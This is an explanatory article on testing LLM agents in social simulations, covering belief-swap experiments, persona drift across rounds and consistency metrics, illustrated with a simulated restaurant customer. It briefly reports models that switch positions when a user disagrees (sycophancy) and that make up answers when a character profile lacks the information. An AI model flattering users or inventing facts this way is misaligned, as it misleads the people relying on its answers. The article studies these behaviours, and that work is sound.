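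Beliefs about age groups are somewhat different from Lin's beliefs about a restaurant, but the team's other experiment is more similar. A model playing one persona forecast its own transfers over several rounds to a partner who always returned \$1, \$3 or \$5. The team measured the average absolute difference between the forecast and actual amounts. An agent that forecasts \$5, \$5 and \$4 but sends \$5, \$3 and \$1 has an error of (0 + 2 + 3)/3, or \$1.67.

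The error grew almost steadily as the forecasts extended from one round ahead to six, except when the smaller Llama faced the \$3 and \$5 partners. Some growth is natural, since one unexpected transfer changes the history that all later transfers depend on. But in a long simulation, beliefs collected at the start may be a poor guide to the later rounds, so it makes sense to ask for them again during the run.

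### Surveys first, conversations second

Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, applied a similar approach, which they call Latent Profiling, to conversations. They first surveyed each agent alone, asking it to rate statements such as "Coca-Cola is better than Pepsi" from 1 to 5 and to answer nine yes-or-no questions about how easily others change its mind. They then paired the agents to discuss the topic, and an LLM judge scored how much the two agreed at the end, from 1 to 5.

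Theories of human attitudes and persuasion supplied six predictions. The detailed results below are for Gemma 3 12B, and the last column covers all nine models:

| Prediction | Result for Gemma 3 12B | Models that passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents with similar preferences agree more | Agreement fell from 3.76 for identical preferences to 1.90 for opposite ones | 5 of 9 |
| Telling both agents to take a firm stance makes like-minded pairs agree more and opposed pairs agree less | Both kinds of pair agreed more, by 0.48 and 0.20 | 1 of 9 |
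| A shared dislike unites a pair as much as a shared liking | 2.6 for a shared dislike, 4.8 for a shared liking | 0 of 9 |
| If two agents have the same preference, the topic makes no difference | Agreement varied by up to 0.71 between more and less contentious topics | 0 of 9 |
| Pairs that are more open to persuasion agree more | They did | 7 of 9 |
| Among opposed pairs, the least open agree least | The least open agreed most | 1 of 9 |

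A researcher who checked only the first prediction would conclude that preferences govern behaviour in Gemma 3 12B. The shared-dislike result shows that this check isn't enough. In a simulation of the restaurant dispute, if two customers who both distrust the chain argued instead of encouraging each other, outrage would spread too slowly.

That result calls for some caution, for two reasons. The judge may have mistaken agreement between the speakers for agreement with the statement. Two people can also reject the same statement for opposite reasons and argue about it, for instance if one thinks taxes are too high and the other thinks they are unfair to the poor. Reading a sample of these conversations would show how often either happens.

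### Stronger models, without personas

The models in both studies are weak by current standards. Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 date from 2024, and the largest agent model that Mooney and colleagues tested has 12 billion parameters. The closest tests on stronger models don't use personas, but their results are more encouraging.

Yamin and colleagues asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout for the probability that a patient had a condition and, separately, for a diagnosis. If the stated probability contains all the information the model acts on, the diagnosis should not help an observer who already knows that probability predict whether the patient has the condition. The diagnosis improved the observer's predictions in every combination of model and task, but it cut the prediction error by only about 5% or 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, compared with 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

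Smolin and Wilder went further and asked whether a single number could explain many different responses. They gave nine models 16 questions and decisions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, the deception game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. From some of the responses they inferred a belief strength $z$ between 0 and 1, which they used to predict the others. For a yes-or-no decision, their formula is

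$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta \log\frac{z}{1-z}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model says yes, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted for each kind of decision. Because $\beta$ has to be positive, a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely.

For the most capable models, the predictions put 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Less capable models did much worse. In the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses combined. With such a model, a researcher may only need to ask Lin how likely it is that the chain is lying.

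Better models may therefore solve much of the problem, but these tasks have one clear question and no character to play. Lin's decisions also depend on a personality, a mood and a memory, any of which can conflict with Lin's beliefs. Finding out whether the improvement carries over to such agents would require rerunning the Trust Game or Latent Profiling on current models.

### When the belief is fine and the action still isn't

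Actions depend on desires as well as beliefs, so a failed prediction doesn't reveal which of them was off. Okcu and colleagues define a belief–action gap that takes both into account:

$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_b[V(a')] - \mathbb{E}_b[V(a)]$$

$V(a)$ is how much the agent values the result of action $a$, and $\mathbb{E}_b$ is the average over the situations the agent considers possible, weighted by its beliefs. The gap is the value the agent loses by not taking the best action given its own beliefs.

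Suppose Lin is 70% sure that the chain is lying. Asking a critical question is worth 8 to Lin if the chain is lying and 4 if it isn't. Thanking the chain is worth 1 if it is lying and 7 if it isn't. Asking the question therefore has an expected value of 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.8, and thanking the chain has an expected value of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 7 = 2.8. If Lin thanks the chain, the gap between the better action and the chosen one is 6.8 − 2.8 = 4.

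In the grid experiment, the average gap fell from 0.467 when the model acted immediately to 0.268 when it reasoned first. But the team had to infer the agent's values from its choices, and after reasoning, the inferred values predicted only 45% of new actions, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. Some of the measured gap therefore probably comes from estimating those values badly. The clearest failures, which don't depend on that estimate, are three examples in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and then walked into it.

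### Changing the reasoning, from 2023 to now

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested written reasoning by cutting it short or removing steps and checking whether the answer changed. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) similarly replaces the whole reasoning with three dots or plants a mistake that implies the opposite answer. If the answer stays the same in both cases, the model probably didn't need the reasoning.

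For agents, the steps after the change also matter, so *Project Ariadne* (2026) replaces one step with a contradictory one and reruns the agent from that point, letting the later steps adapt. *RFEval* (2026) calls reasoning faithful only if it takes the same position as the answer and also influences it. Reading Lin's log can establish that the reasoning and answer agree, but an intervention is needed to establish that one influences the other.

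In several experiments, agents closely followed the reasoning they were given. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) planted a plausible but wrong reason in 400 choices between two actions in simulated household tasks. The original model took the action that the planted reason favoured 81.75% of the time. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), an agent had to handle files that could be locked. Qwen3-8B tended to go by a file's old status when it acted without reasoning after the status had changed. When the researchers supplied reasoning, its action largely followed that reasoning.

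This doesn't contradict the findings about missing explanations, because a model can follow its written reasoning even when that reasoning omits some of what influenced the model. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* also links the causal role of reasoning to the difficulty of the task. A language model can write a sceptical comment about a restaurant without any reasoning, so Lin's recorded beliefs could be decorative even if the same model depends on its reasoning in harder tasks.

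Sobotka and colleagues found that beliefs written into the prompt affected a model's moves in strategic games more than beliefs that existed only in its internal states. Neither kind consistently led to better results, and playing the best response to the internal beliefs would have raised the payoff in about 95% of games.

### A small belief-swap protocol

To test whether Lin's suspicion affects what Lin posts, a researcher can proceed as follows:

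1. Choose a round in which the belief ought to matter, and save the agent's state right after the belief step.
2. Write down which action should become more or less common if the belief changes.
3. Make a copy in which the relevant belief says the opposite. Adjust any memory or emotion that depends on it.
4. Make a control copy in which an irrelevant belief says the opposite. The edit should be about as long and in the same part of the prompt.
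5. Let the original and both copies generate new desires, intentions and actions, many times each and under the simulation's normal settings.

The new belief must not mention the action. A belief such as "The chain is honest, so I have no reason to comment" would only test whether the agent follows instructions. The test must also remove the agent's old desires, because an agent that still has a very high desire for information will probably ask its question whatever it now believes.

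Here are invented results for 20 runs of each version:

| Version | What Lin believes about the chain | What Lin believes about the weather | Sceptical comments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | It is hiding how it cooks | It will rain this weekend | 14 of 20 |
| Relevant swap | It is open about how it cooks | It will rain this weekend | 3 of 20 |
| Control swap | It is hiding how it cooks | It will be sunny this weekend | 13 of 20 |

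The effect of the belief is the difference between the control swap and the relevant swap, 0.65 − 0.15 = 0.50. Comparing with the control instead of the original removes any effect of editing as such. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{20} + \frac{0.15 \times 0.85}{20}} = 0.13$$

so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.24 to 0.76. That is wide, but it's enough to say that this belief matters in this situation. For a claim about the agents in general, the researcher would repeat the test in other situations and with other agents, then average the effects for each agent first.

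If the control swap had cut the comments as much as the relevant swap did, the agent would be reacting to any edit. But passing the control test proves little without the relevant swap, because the agent that posts "Show us the kitchen" whatever it reads would also pass. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) edited the premises of logic puzzles. Late in training, the model answered 97% of the puzzles correctly when the edit left the right answer unchanged, but only 21% when the edit changed it. A model that ignored every edit would produce the same pattern.

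If neither swap makes a difference, the belief field may have no effect on what Lin does, or something else may be producing the same comment, such as Lin's suspicious persona or the many accusations in the feed. Running the swap with a neutral feed can separate these explanations, as can planting a suspicious belief in an agent with a trusting persona.

The agent will probably not notice the edit. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that models had only a slight ability to tell when someone had altered their reasoning. A belief that contradicts Lin's own earlier posts may be easier to spot, which is another reason to adjust the memories.

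### When the researcher's beliefs replace the agent's

Mannekote and colleagues also changed beliefs in the Trust Game. They gave the models either their own earlier predictions about how traits affect trust, or altered versions of them. The slightly altered predictions had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the originals, and the heavily altered ones 0.20. Each number below is the correlation between the simulated behaviour and the beliefs in the prompt, or the model's own beliefs where the prompt contained none:

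| Beliefs in the prompt | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| The model's own | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Slightly altered | 0.08 | 0.30 | −0.14 |
| Heavily altered | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Repeating a model's own beliefs to it made both Llama models more consistent and Gemma less so. Giving models altered beliefs worked badly in almost every case, and the team concludes that imposed beliefs tend to undermine consistency.

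The larger Llama's drop from 0.50 to 0.30 may have occurred because the imposed beliefs had little effect on its behaviour, rather than because they disrupted it. Its behaviour has a correlation of 0.50 with its own beliefs, which have correlations of 0.80 with the slightly altered beliefs and 0.20 with the heavily altered ones. If the alterations are unrelated to its behaviour, we'd expect its behaviour to have correlations of about 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40 with the slightly altered beliefs and 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10 with the heavily altered ones. The actual figures of 0.30 and 0.20 are not far off, given how rough these correlations are.

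This is still a problem for anyone who wants to simulate a population with particular beliefs. A researcher might write into the prompts that older customers are more forgiving of restaurant chains, and get agents that behave as they would have without that statement.

### Comparing the agent's reasons with people's

An agent can act on its beliefs and still have reasons that no real customer would have. In the sunscreen study, Pandey and Jajoo quantified this by sorting what people wrote into seven kinds of reason, such as price, trust in the evidence, and texture. They scored each reason +1 if it favored buying, −1 if it was against buying, and 0 if it didn't come up. "Too expensive for daily use" would score −1 for price.

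A statistical model then predicted how likely each person was to buy each product, on a scale from 1 to 5. It was off by 0.863 points on average when given only personal details, sunscreen habits and the product description. Adding the person's reasons reduced the error to 0.625. This improvement probably overstates how much the reasons influenced the decision, because people wrote them after giving their rating and may have been justifying it.

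The team also had an LLM work out each person's reasons from the same background information, without seeing what the person had written. They tested this on 30 difficult cases:

| Reasons that the statistical model received | Average error |
| --- | --- |
| The person's own | 1.278 |
| None | 1.760 |
| Human reasons shuffled between cases | 1.853 |
| The LLM's | 2.276 |

The LLM's reasons were worse than no reasons, and even worse than reasons from the wrong case. Its list included 62.5% of the reasons people gave, but only 21% of the reasons on the list matched theirs, which suggests that the list was roughly three times as long as people's. The LLM also tended to get wrong whether a reason counted for or against the product. One person doubted that plant-based ingredients could protect the skin, but a simulated customer may count those ingredients in the product's favour because the advertisement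 presents them that way.

Thirty cases chosen for their difficulty don't show how well an LLM handles typical ones. But the same error could easily affect Lin. After reading the chain's press release, an agent might record "fresh ingredients" and "family recipes" as reasons to forgive it, when a suspicious customer would dismiss them as spin.

Simulated people also change their beliefs differently from real ones. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, compared six LLMs with 391 people in the UK who had read Reddit comments on three topics. The simulated people changed their minds more often than the real ones, but by less each time, and the models couldn't predict which comments people would find convincing. The models also failed to predict people's initial opinions from their personas. Given the real initial opinions,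 five of the six showed no overall lean in one direction. Simulations that take their agents' starting opinions from real users, as POSIM does, are therefore more trustworthy than those that leave them to the model.

Li and colleagues propose a test called RECAP, in which researchers interview people about an issue and turn their explanations into a diagram of causes and effects. For example, a person might think that openness about surveillance cameras reduces crime and eases worries about privacy. The test would compare an agent's diagram with the person's, then change one part, such as how open the authorities are, and check whether the agent's other beliefs change sensibly. The design is attractive, but it is still a proposal without results.

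### People don't always act on their beliefs either

Economists have long known that people's stated preferences differ from the ones their choices reveal, so the failures in the Trust Game and in Latent Profiling may not count against the agents.

Li and colleagues want an agent's contradictions to have a history, and they also want the agent to revise its beliefs sensibly when an assumption changes. For example, an agent that opposes surveillance cameras might hear that the neighbourhood itself would run them. Whether it changes its mind should depend on why it opposed them. They say most models just rephrase their earlier position.

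The belief swap fits that standard because Lin can be moody and unpredictable as long as the belief makes some difference in the right direction. Smolin and Wilder also treat each response as a noisy sign of a belief, so a few contradictions don't count as failure. But neither approach establishes how large the difference should be. Mooney and colleagues took their six predictions from theories about people rather than from people who had gone through the same surveys and conversations, so real pairs might fail some of them too.

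The best answer is to run the same test on people where possible. Suppose researchers convince some real customers that the chain is honest, and the share who post sceptical comments falls by 10 percentage points. If the same change of belief cuts Lin's rate of sceptical comments by 50 points, Lin passes the belief swap easily but responds far more strongly than people do. A simulation with agents like that would greatly exaggerate the effect of an apology.

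## Measuring whether an agent keeps its personality across rounds

A belief swap tests an agent at one moment. Over a long run, Lin's personality could gradually change even if Lin acted on its beliefs in every round. To detect this, a researcher has to decide beforehand which changes would be a fault, then measure Lin's personality several times during the run.

### What should stay fixed and what may change

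Psychologists distinguish traits from states. A trait is a general pattern of thinking, feeling and behaving that stays fairly stable over time. The best-known list of traits is the Big Five (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability). A state has the same content as a trait but doesn't last as long, as *Does Intraindividual Variability of Personality States Improve Perspective Taking?* explains. For example, an introvert who talks all evening at a wedding is in an extraverted state.

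For Lin, the distinction might look like this:

| | Example | When a change is a fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | Age, job, home town | Nothing in the simulation brought it about |
| Traits | Suspicious of companies, curious | Lin's typical behaviour shifts over several rounds |
| Manner | Short, sarcastic comments | Lin starts to write like a press officer |
| Opinions | "The chain is hiding how it cooks" | Lin has met no new evidence or argument |
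| Mood | Angry | The mood has nothing to do with recent events |

Opinions are the hardest to score, because learning and drift can look the same. One way to separate them is to run two copies of Lin, showing one footage from the chain's kitchens and the other the same number of posts about unrelated things. If Lin's distrust of the chain, rated from 0 to 10, falls from 8 to 5 with the footage and from 8 to 7 without it, one point of the fall is drift and the footage explains the other two. Showing both copies an accusation against a bank would also reveal whether the trait itself has changed. If the copy that saw the footage now trusts the bank as well, the footage has changed the trait and not only Lin's opinion about restaurants.

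### How steady real people are

Psychologists check a questionnaire's reliability by giving it to the same people twice and correlating the two sets of scores. The gap between sittings has to be long enough for people to forget their answers and short enough that their personalities don't change. *Test-retest reliability of the HEXACO-100* discusses gaps of about two weeks to two months.

*Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters* reports correlations over five weeks of 0.68 to 0.93 for the Big Five scales but only 0.37 to 0.77 for moods. *Psychometric Evaluation of Chinese-Language 44-Item and 10-Item Big Five Personality Inventories* reports correlations of 0.69 to 0.77 for the 44-item questionnaire over five to six weeks.

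These figures are a poor target for agents because people have to answer from what they know about themselves, while an agent can usually consult the persona in its prompt each time. A correlation also doesn't reflect any change that affects everyone equally. If every agent's score fell by three points between two measurements, the correlation would still be 1, so researchers should report the average change too.

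People's momentary behaviour is much less steady than their questionnaire answers. The usual measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of all variation that lies between people:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

*Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* cites values of 0.18 to 0.33 for the share of variation in momentary Big Five states that comes from differences between people. At least two thirds of the variation therefore lies within the same person at different moments. *How Stable, Really?* summarises studies by Fleeson and Gallagher that found the same pattern, though people's traits still predicted their average behaviour well.

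Averaging explains how both can be true. If the fluctuations are independent, the expected correlation between two averages of $m$ moments each is

$$r_m = \frac{m \cdot \text{ICC}}{1 + (m-1)\,\text{ICC}}$$

With an ICC of 0.25, measurements from two single moments correlate at 0.25, but two averages of 12 moments each correlate at 0.80. *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?* reports a similar pattern in real data. Much of the variation in daily behaviour lay within each person, yet weekly averages of trait-related experiences correlated at about 0.93 to 0.96 from one week to the next.

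A researcher should therefore allow an agent more deviation from its personality in a single round than in its average across rounds. One friendly comment from Lin means little, but four friendly rounds in a row with no good news about the chain would be a warning sign.

### Four measures and their blind spots

| Measure | How it works | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated questionnaire | The agent answers the same questions about itself at several points | Whether it behaves as it describes itself |
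| Observer rating | A person or LLM judge who sees only the behaviour rates the trait | Traits that the situation gave no chance to show |
| Inferred persona | A judge reconstructs the persona from behaviour and compares it with the assigned one | Whether a stranger's persona would fit just as well |
| Line consistency | A judge compares each line with the persona or with earlier lines | Whether a change was justified, and whether the agent is merely bland |

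*How Far Are LLMs from Believable AI?* (Xiao, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early benchmark, SimulateBench, in which ten models played 65 characters from television series and answered 8,400 multiple-choice questions about them. GPT-4 had the highest consistency score, 0.77. Its answers were nearly perfect when the profile contained the information, but often made up when it didn't. For unanswerable questions about relationships, only 6% of its answers acknowledged that the information was missing. The benchmark mainly tested how well a model used a profile, so it is of historical interest for studying behaviour over many rounds.

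Open questions can replace the multiple-choice format. In *SPASM* (2026), agents answer the same questions about their motives and goals before and during a conversation. A program converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measures its distance from the embedding of the first answer. This method needs no judge, but a large distance doesn't show whether the change was justified, and the method measures only how agents describe themselves.

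### Steady answers, fading behaviour

Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Personas*, combined a questionnaire with observer ratings. They chose traits of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), such as distractibility, restlessness and impulsiveness, as a test case because these depart from the average behaviour that models tend towards. The clinical questionnaire has a self-report version and an observer version, both scored from 0 to 36.

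Seven models played people with high, moderate or low levels of these traits, or had no persona. The team wrote each persona in three ways meant to be equivalent: sentences with words like "often" and "sometimes", ratings out of 7, and a paraphrase in a different order.

In the first experiment, which comprised 3,473 separate conversations, each agent described a typical workday and then filled in the questionnaire. Three LLMs that didn't know the persona rated the description. The second experiment comprised 1,370 conversations of 18 turns with a neutral partner who only asked simple follow-up questions. The team took both measurements after turns 6, 12 and 18:

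| Persona | Self-report, turn 6 → 18 | Observer rating, turn 6 → 18 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | 28.2 → 28.4 | 17.5 → 14.0 |
| Moderate | 16.8 → 16.8 | 13.2 → 10.8 |
| Low | 0.8 → 0.9 | 0.1 → 0.3 |
| None | 14.9 → 15.3 | 1.4 → 1.8 |

The agents with the high persona described themselves the same way throughout, but their observer ratings fell by 3.5 points, a fifth of the initial score and about one standard deviation. The raters judged the whole conversation so far, so the ratings at turn 18 included the early turns, and the persona may have faded even more in the agents' behaviour over the last six turns. But Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues point out that LLM raters may simply score long texts differently.

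The bottom row gives another reason to distrust questionnaires. The observers saw almost no symptoms in agents without a persona, yet these agents reported nearly as many as those with the moderate persona.

### Why small variance shares can hide drift

The team also calculated how much of the variation in scores came from each source:

| Source of variation | Self-report, single conversations | Observer, single conversations | Self-report, 18 turns | Observer, 18 turns |
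| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persona | 92.3% | 89.5% | 90.8% | 80.3% |
| Model | 0.3% | 2.6% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| Prompt version | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| Turn | – | – | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| Conversation | – | – | 5.5% | 5.7% |
| Unexplained | 6.8% | 7.2% | 2.6% | 6.9% |

The persona clearly matters, but its share is so large partly because the study compared people with almost no symptoms to people with many. Personas would differ less in a simulation full of suspicious restaurant customers, so the same amount of noise would make up a larger share.

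The 1.3% for turns includes the fall of 3.5 points. It looks negligible because the differences between personas are much larger, and because the statistical model estimates one average effect of time for all personas, including those whose scores were already too low to fall.

The share for prompt versions is misleading for the same reasons. In the single conversations, agents with the moderate persona averaged 21.1 on the self-report when the persona was written in sentences and 15.1 when it was written as ratings. With the high persona, scores were slightly higher for ratings than for sentences, so the effects partly cancelled out. The moderate versions also weren't quite equivalent, since only the ratings version included the detail that the agents' lapses caused "only minor disruption".

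Models differed a lot in how well they kept up the high persona:

| Model | Observer rating, turn 6 → 18 | Change in rating | Change in self-report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19.7 → 18.4 | −1.3 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.3 → 18.7 | −1.6 | +1.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 15.0 → 11.9 | −3.1 | −0.4 |
| Grok 4.1 | 15.9 → 12.4 | −3.5 | −0.5 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 17.1 → 12.7 | −4.4 | +0.5 |
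| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.6 → 11.8 | −4.8 | −0.1 |
| GPT 5.1 | 17.5 → 12.0 | −5.5 | +0.2 |

The paper's main text describes Claude as the most stable model for this persona, although Gemini declined slightly less in the detailed results. The self-reports could not have predicted the ranking, since GPT 5.1's observer ratings fell the most while its self-report hardly changed.

### A trait needs a chance to show

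An agent may show fewer signs of a trait because the conversation has moved on. Someone who moves from describing a chaotic meeting to talking about dinner has fewer reasons to mention losing focus.

The same team tested this in a follow-up, *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026), in which five models played students in conversations about school. In the open version, another LLM generated follow-up questions freely. In the scripted version, the questions were fixed and repeatedly covered situations in which the traits would matter, such as lectures, group work and homework. This time the observers rated only the latest three turns at each check.

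The observer rating for the high persona fell by 4.0 points out of 36 in the open conversations, but by only 0.1 in the scripted ones. So the agents could still show the trait when the situation called for it, and "drift" may be the wrong word for much of the decline. However, the scripted version also removed the LLM that played the conversation partner, whose replies may have contributed to the decline. The script also asked about homework three times, which prompts an agent rather directly to talk about trouble with homework.

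A researcher can measure Lin's suspicion as the share of posts about companies that draw a suspicious comment from Lin. If Lin makes eight suspicious comments on ten such posts in the first four rounds and four on five in the last four, the rate is 80% both times, so the drop in the number of comments doesn't indicate drift. When the feed contains too few posts about companies, the researcher can add a standard test post every few rounds, preferably to a copy of the agent so that the post doesn't influence the simulation.

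### Self-reports that don't predict behaviour

Even a steady self-report is of little use if it doesn't predict what the agent does. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 models questionnaires on the Big Five and self-regulation, then compared the answers with five measures of behaviour from four kinds of task:

- **Risk-taking:** the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards earn points and bad ones lose them.
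- **Social bias:** the model matches words such as "good" and "bad" with names typical of different social groups.
- **Honesty:** the model answers factual questions and states its confidence, then states it again on review. One score compares confidence with accuracy, the other compares the two statements of confidence.
- **Sycophancy:** the model answers a moral dilemma, then sees it again with the opposite opinion from a user. Switching sides counts as sycophancy.

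About 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, more than chance alone should produce. But only 52% of those links went in the direction known from research on people, close to the 50% expected by chance. Larger models did somewhat better. Across all links, significant or not, the direction matched that research 82% of the time for Qwen3 235B, 68% for GPT-4o and 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though only Qwen's result was clearly above chance.

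This part of the study may be too strict a test of the models. None of them was playing a particular person, so one model's self-reports varied only with the system prompt, the temperature and chance. In people, the links between self-reports and behavior come from comparing individuals who differ. Comparing repeated runs of one model is more like asking whether somebody takes more risks on days when they rate themselves slightly higher on a questionnaire.

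The second part is more relevant to simulations because Han and colleagues assigned personas. They then tried to infer from a model's scores whether it had one. For an agreeable persona, an increase of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the model had it by at least 37, holding the other traits constant. For sycophancy, which should be more common in agreeable people, the factor was between 0.95 and 1.38, depending on how the team wrote the persona. They couldn't tell from risk-taking whether a model had a persona with high self-regulation.

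In *Stable Personas*, by contrast, personas strongly affected how agents described a workday. The difference may lie in the task, since describing a workday gives the model an opportunity to show its character, while nothing in a card game reminds it that it is supposed to be cautious. The models in *The Personality Illusion* are also old by now, and Han and colleagues left reasoning models to future work.

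A test of Lin's personality should therefore include choices that depend on suspicion without mentioning it. For example, the chain could offer a free meal to anyone who registers with a phone number. If Lin describes itself as deeply suspicious but signs up at once, the questionnaire measured little more than its ability to repeat its persona.

### Checking each line against the others

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, work with single lines of dialogue. An LLM judge $J$ returns 1 if two texts are consistent and 0 if they aren't. For a persona $P$ and an agent's lines $r_1, \dots, r_T$, two of their scores are

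$$C_{\text{prompt}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P, r_t), \qquad C_{\text{line}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T} \min_{i<t} J(r_i, r_t)$$

Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of lines that fit the persona. Line-to-line consistency is the share of later lines that don't contradict any earlier line. For a third score, a judge answers questions about the persona after each turn, using only the dialogue. The score is the share of answers that match the persona.

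Suppose Lin writes five comments. The third is "I trust this company completely", and the others are suspicious. Four of the five comments fit the persona, so prompt-to-line consistency is 0.8. But the third comment contradicts the first, and the fourth and fifth contradict the third. Of the four comments that can be checked against an earlier one, only the second passes, so line-to-line consistency is 0.25.

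If Lin had instead stayed trusting from the third comment onwards, line-to-line consistency would again be 1/4, while prompt-to-line consistency would fall to 0.4. The line-to-line score therefore doesn't show whether an agent slipped once or changed character permanently.

The score also tends to fall as conversations get longer. If the judge wrongly labels 1% of pairs of lines as contradictions, and these errors are independent, a perfectly consistent agent scores about 0.95 over 10 lines and 0.75 over 60. That drop would look like drift, so researchers should compare conversations of equal length.

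High agreement between lines doesn't mean the agent is in character, either. In open conversation, Llama 8B scored 0.99 for line-to-line consistency but only 0.62 for prompt-to-line consistency. It almost never contradicted itself, but more than a third of its lines didn't fit the persona.

### Recognising Lin among strangers

The inferred-persona measure avoids asking the agent about itself. POSIM's personality score of 0.661 comes from this method, but it has no baseline.

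A similarity of 0.66 between the judge's description of Lin and Lin's own persona is little evidence of a stable personality if the same description has a similarity of 0.60 to a stranger's persona.

Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* that this problem is likely in practice because the pull towards an "average persona" makes agents resemble each other. In a number-guessing game, for instance, GPT-4 favoured the same numbers as people did but chose the less popular ones much less often. Fewer than half of the 21 simulation studies that Wu and colleagues reviewed explicitly assessed how much behaviour varied.

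If all agents become more average during a run, each may stay fairly similar to its own persona while the differences between them disappear. Here are invented numbers for Lin:

| Rounds | Similarity to Lin's persona | Average similarity to strangers' personas | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–4 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 5–8 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| 9–12 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.06 |

The first column of scores suggests a stable personality, but the last one shows that Lin has become hard to tell apart from everyone else. A single score for all 12 rounds would have hidden this. *AI YOU Town* (2026) criticizes one-off ratings for a related reason, because people who talk to an agent keep revising their view of it as they learn more.

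An even simpler test is to give the judge Lin's comments and ten personas, one of which is Lin's, and ask which fits best. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. The other nine personas should include people of Lin's age who are also angry at the chain; otherwise the judge can succeed by matching the topic. The researcher should also remove names, places and anything else from the comments that identifies Lin but is unrelated to personality.

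### Slowing the drift, or just raising the score

Abdulhai and colleagues trained Llama 8B by rewarding it for lines that the judge found consistent with the persona. Prompt-to-line consistency rose by 58.5% in open conversation, 20.6% when the model played a student and 37.6% when it played a patient in therapy. These gains are less surprising because the reward and the test were the same metric, but human raters also saw an improvement in a small sample of dialogues.

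Untrained models playing depressed patients often acted "cured" after a few kind words. Training against this makes sense, but rewarding a model for staying close to the original description gives it little incentive to show a patient improving, even when the therapy is good. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may penalise justified changes.

Reminders are cheaper than training. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, tested them in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. The agents played students with moderate or high ADHD traits, and four LLM judges rated their latest messages every four turns on a scale from 0 to 54:

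| What the agent received | Average rating, first → last check | Reduction in the rate of decline after the second check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 27.5 → 7.6 | – |
| A two-sentence reminder of its persona | About 27 → 11 | 22–27% |
| The full persona again | About 26 → 13 | 35–38% |
| Instructions about particular behaviours | 26.6 → 18.9 | 87% |

The top row is the clearest evidence that the problem persists in newer models, though some of the decline may again come from a lack of opportunities. Intervening only after an agent had drifted worked no better overall than intervening on a fixed schedule.

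The 87% is impressive but partly circular. The monitoring LLM that wrote the instructions received the agent's scores on the same 18 items that the judges used, along with the target for each, so it could tell the agent to seem more distracted or restless in its next reply. A fairer test would use a different questionnaire, or choices such as how the agent responds to the offer of a free meal.

These conversations also differ from simulations like POSIM, which puts the agent's identity into the belief prompt in every round. That is close to giving Lin the full persona again each time, so Lin's identity may fade less than it would in these conversations. Lin's traits are less protected because the LLM rewrites them every round.

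### When an agent is too stable

An agent can do well on most of these measures while being more consistent than any real person. The agent that posts "Show us the kitchen" in every round never contradicts itself, observers always see suspicion in its posts, and its persona is easy to recognise. If single rounds of agents' behaviour gave an ICC of 0.95, the agents would be behaving like caricatures, since the ICC for people's momentary states is 0.18 to 0.33. This comparison is valid only if the researcher measures the same kind of behaviour in agents and people, at similar intervals, and if the personas differ from each other about as much as the people do.

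An agent's states must vary enough, and they must also vary in response to events. Vaid and Whillans (2026), in *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents*, simulated 300 employees over six workdays. A fixed LLM wrote an account of each day. The models under test read these accounts and rated four states for each employee, including engagement with work and trust in the team.

Of the 34 models with complete results, 26 roughly matched the human balance between differences from person to person and changes within the same person. The models usually got the direction of the effect of a day's events right, but the correlation between those events and the same person's state that day was only about 0.05, compared with 0.20 to 0.70 in studies of people. Squaring the correlations gives the share of day-to-day variation that events explain, which is about 0.25% for the simulated employees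 and 4% to 49% for real ones.

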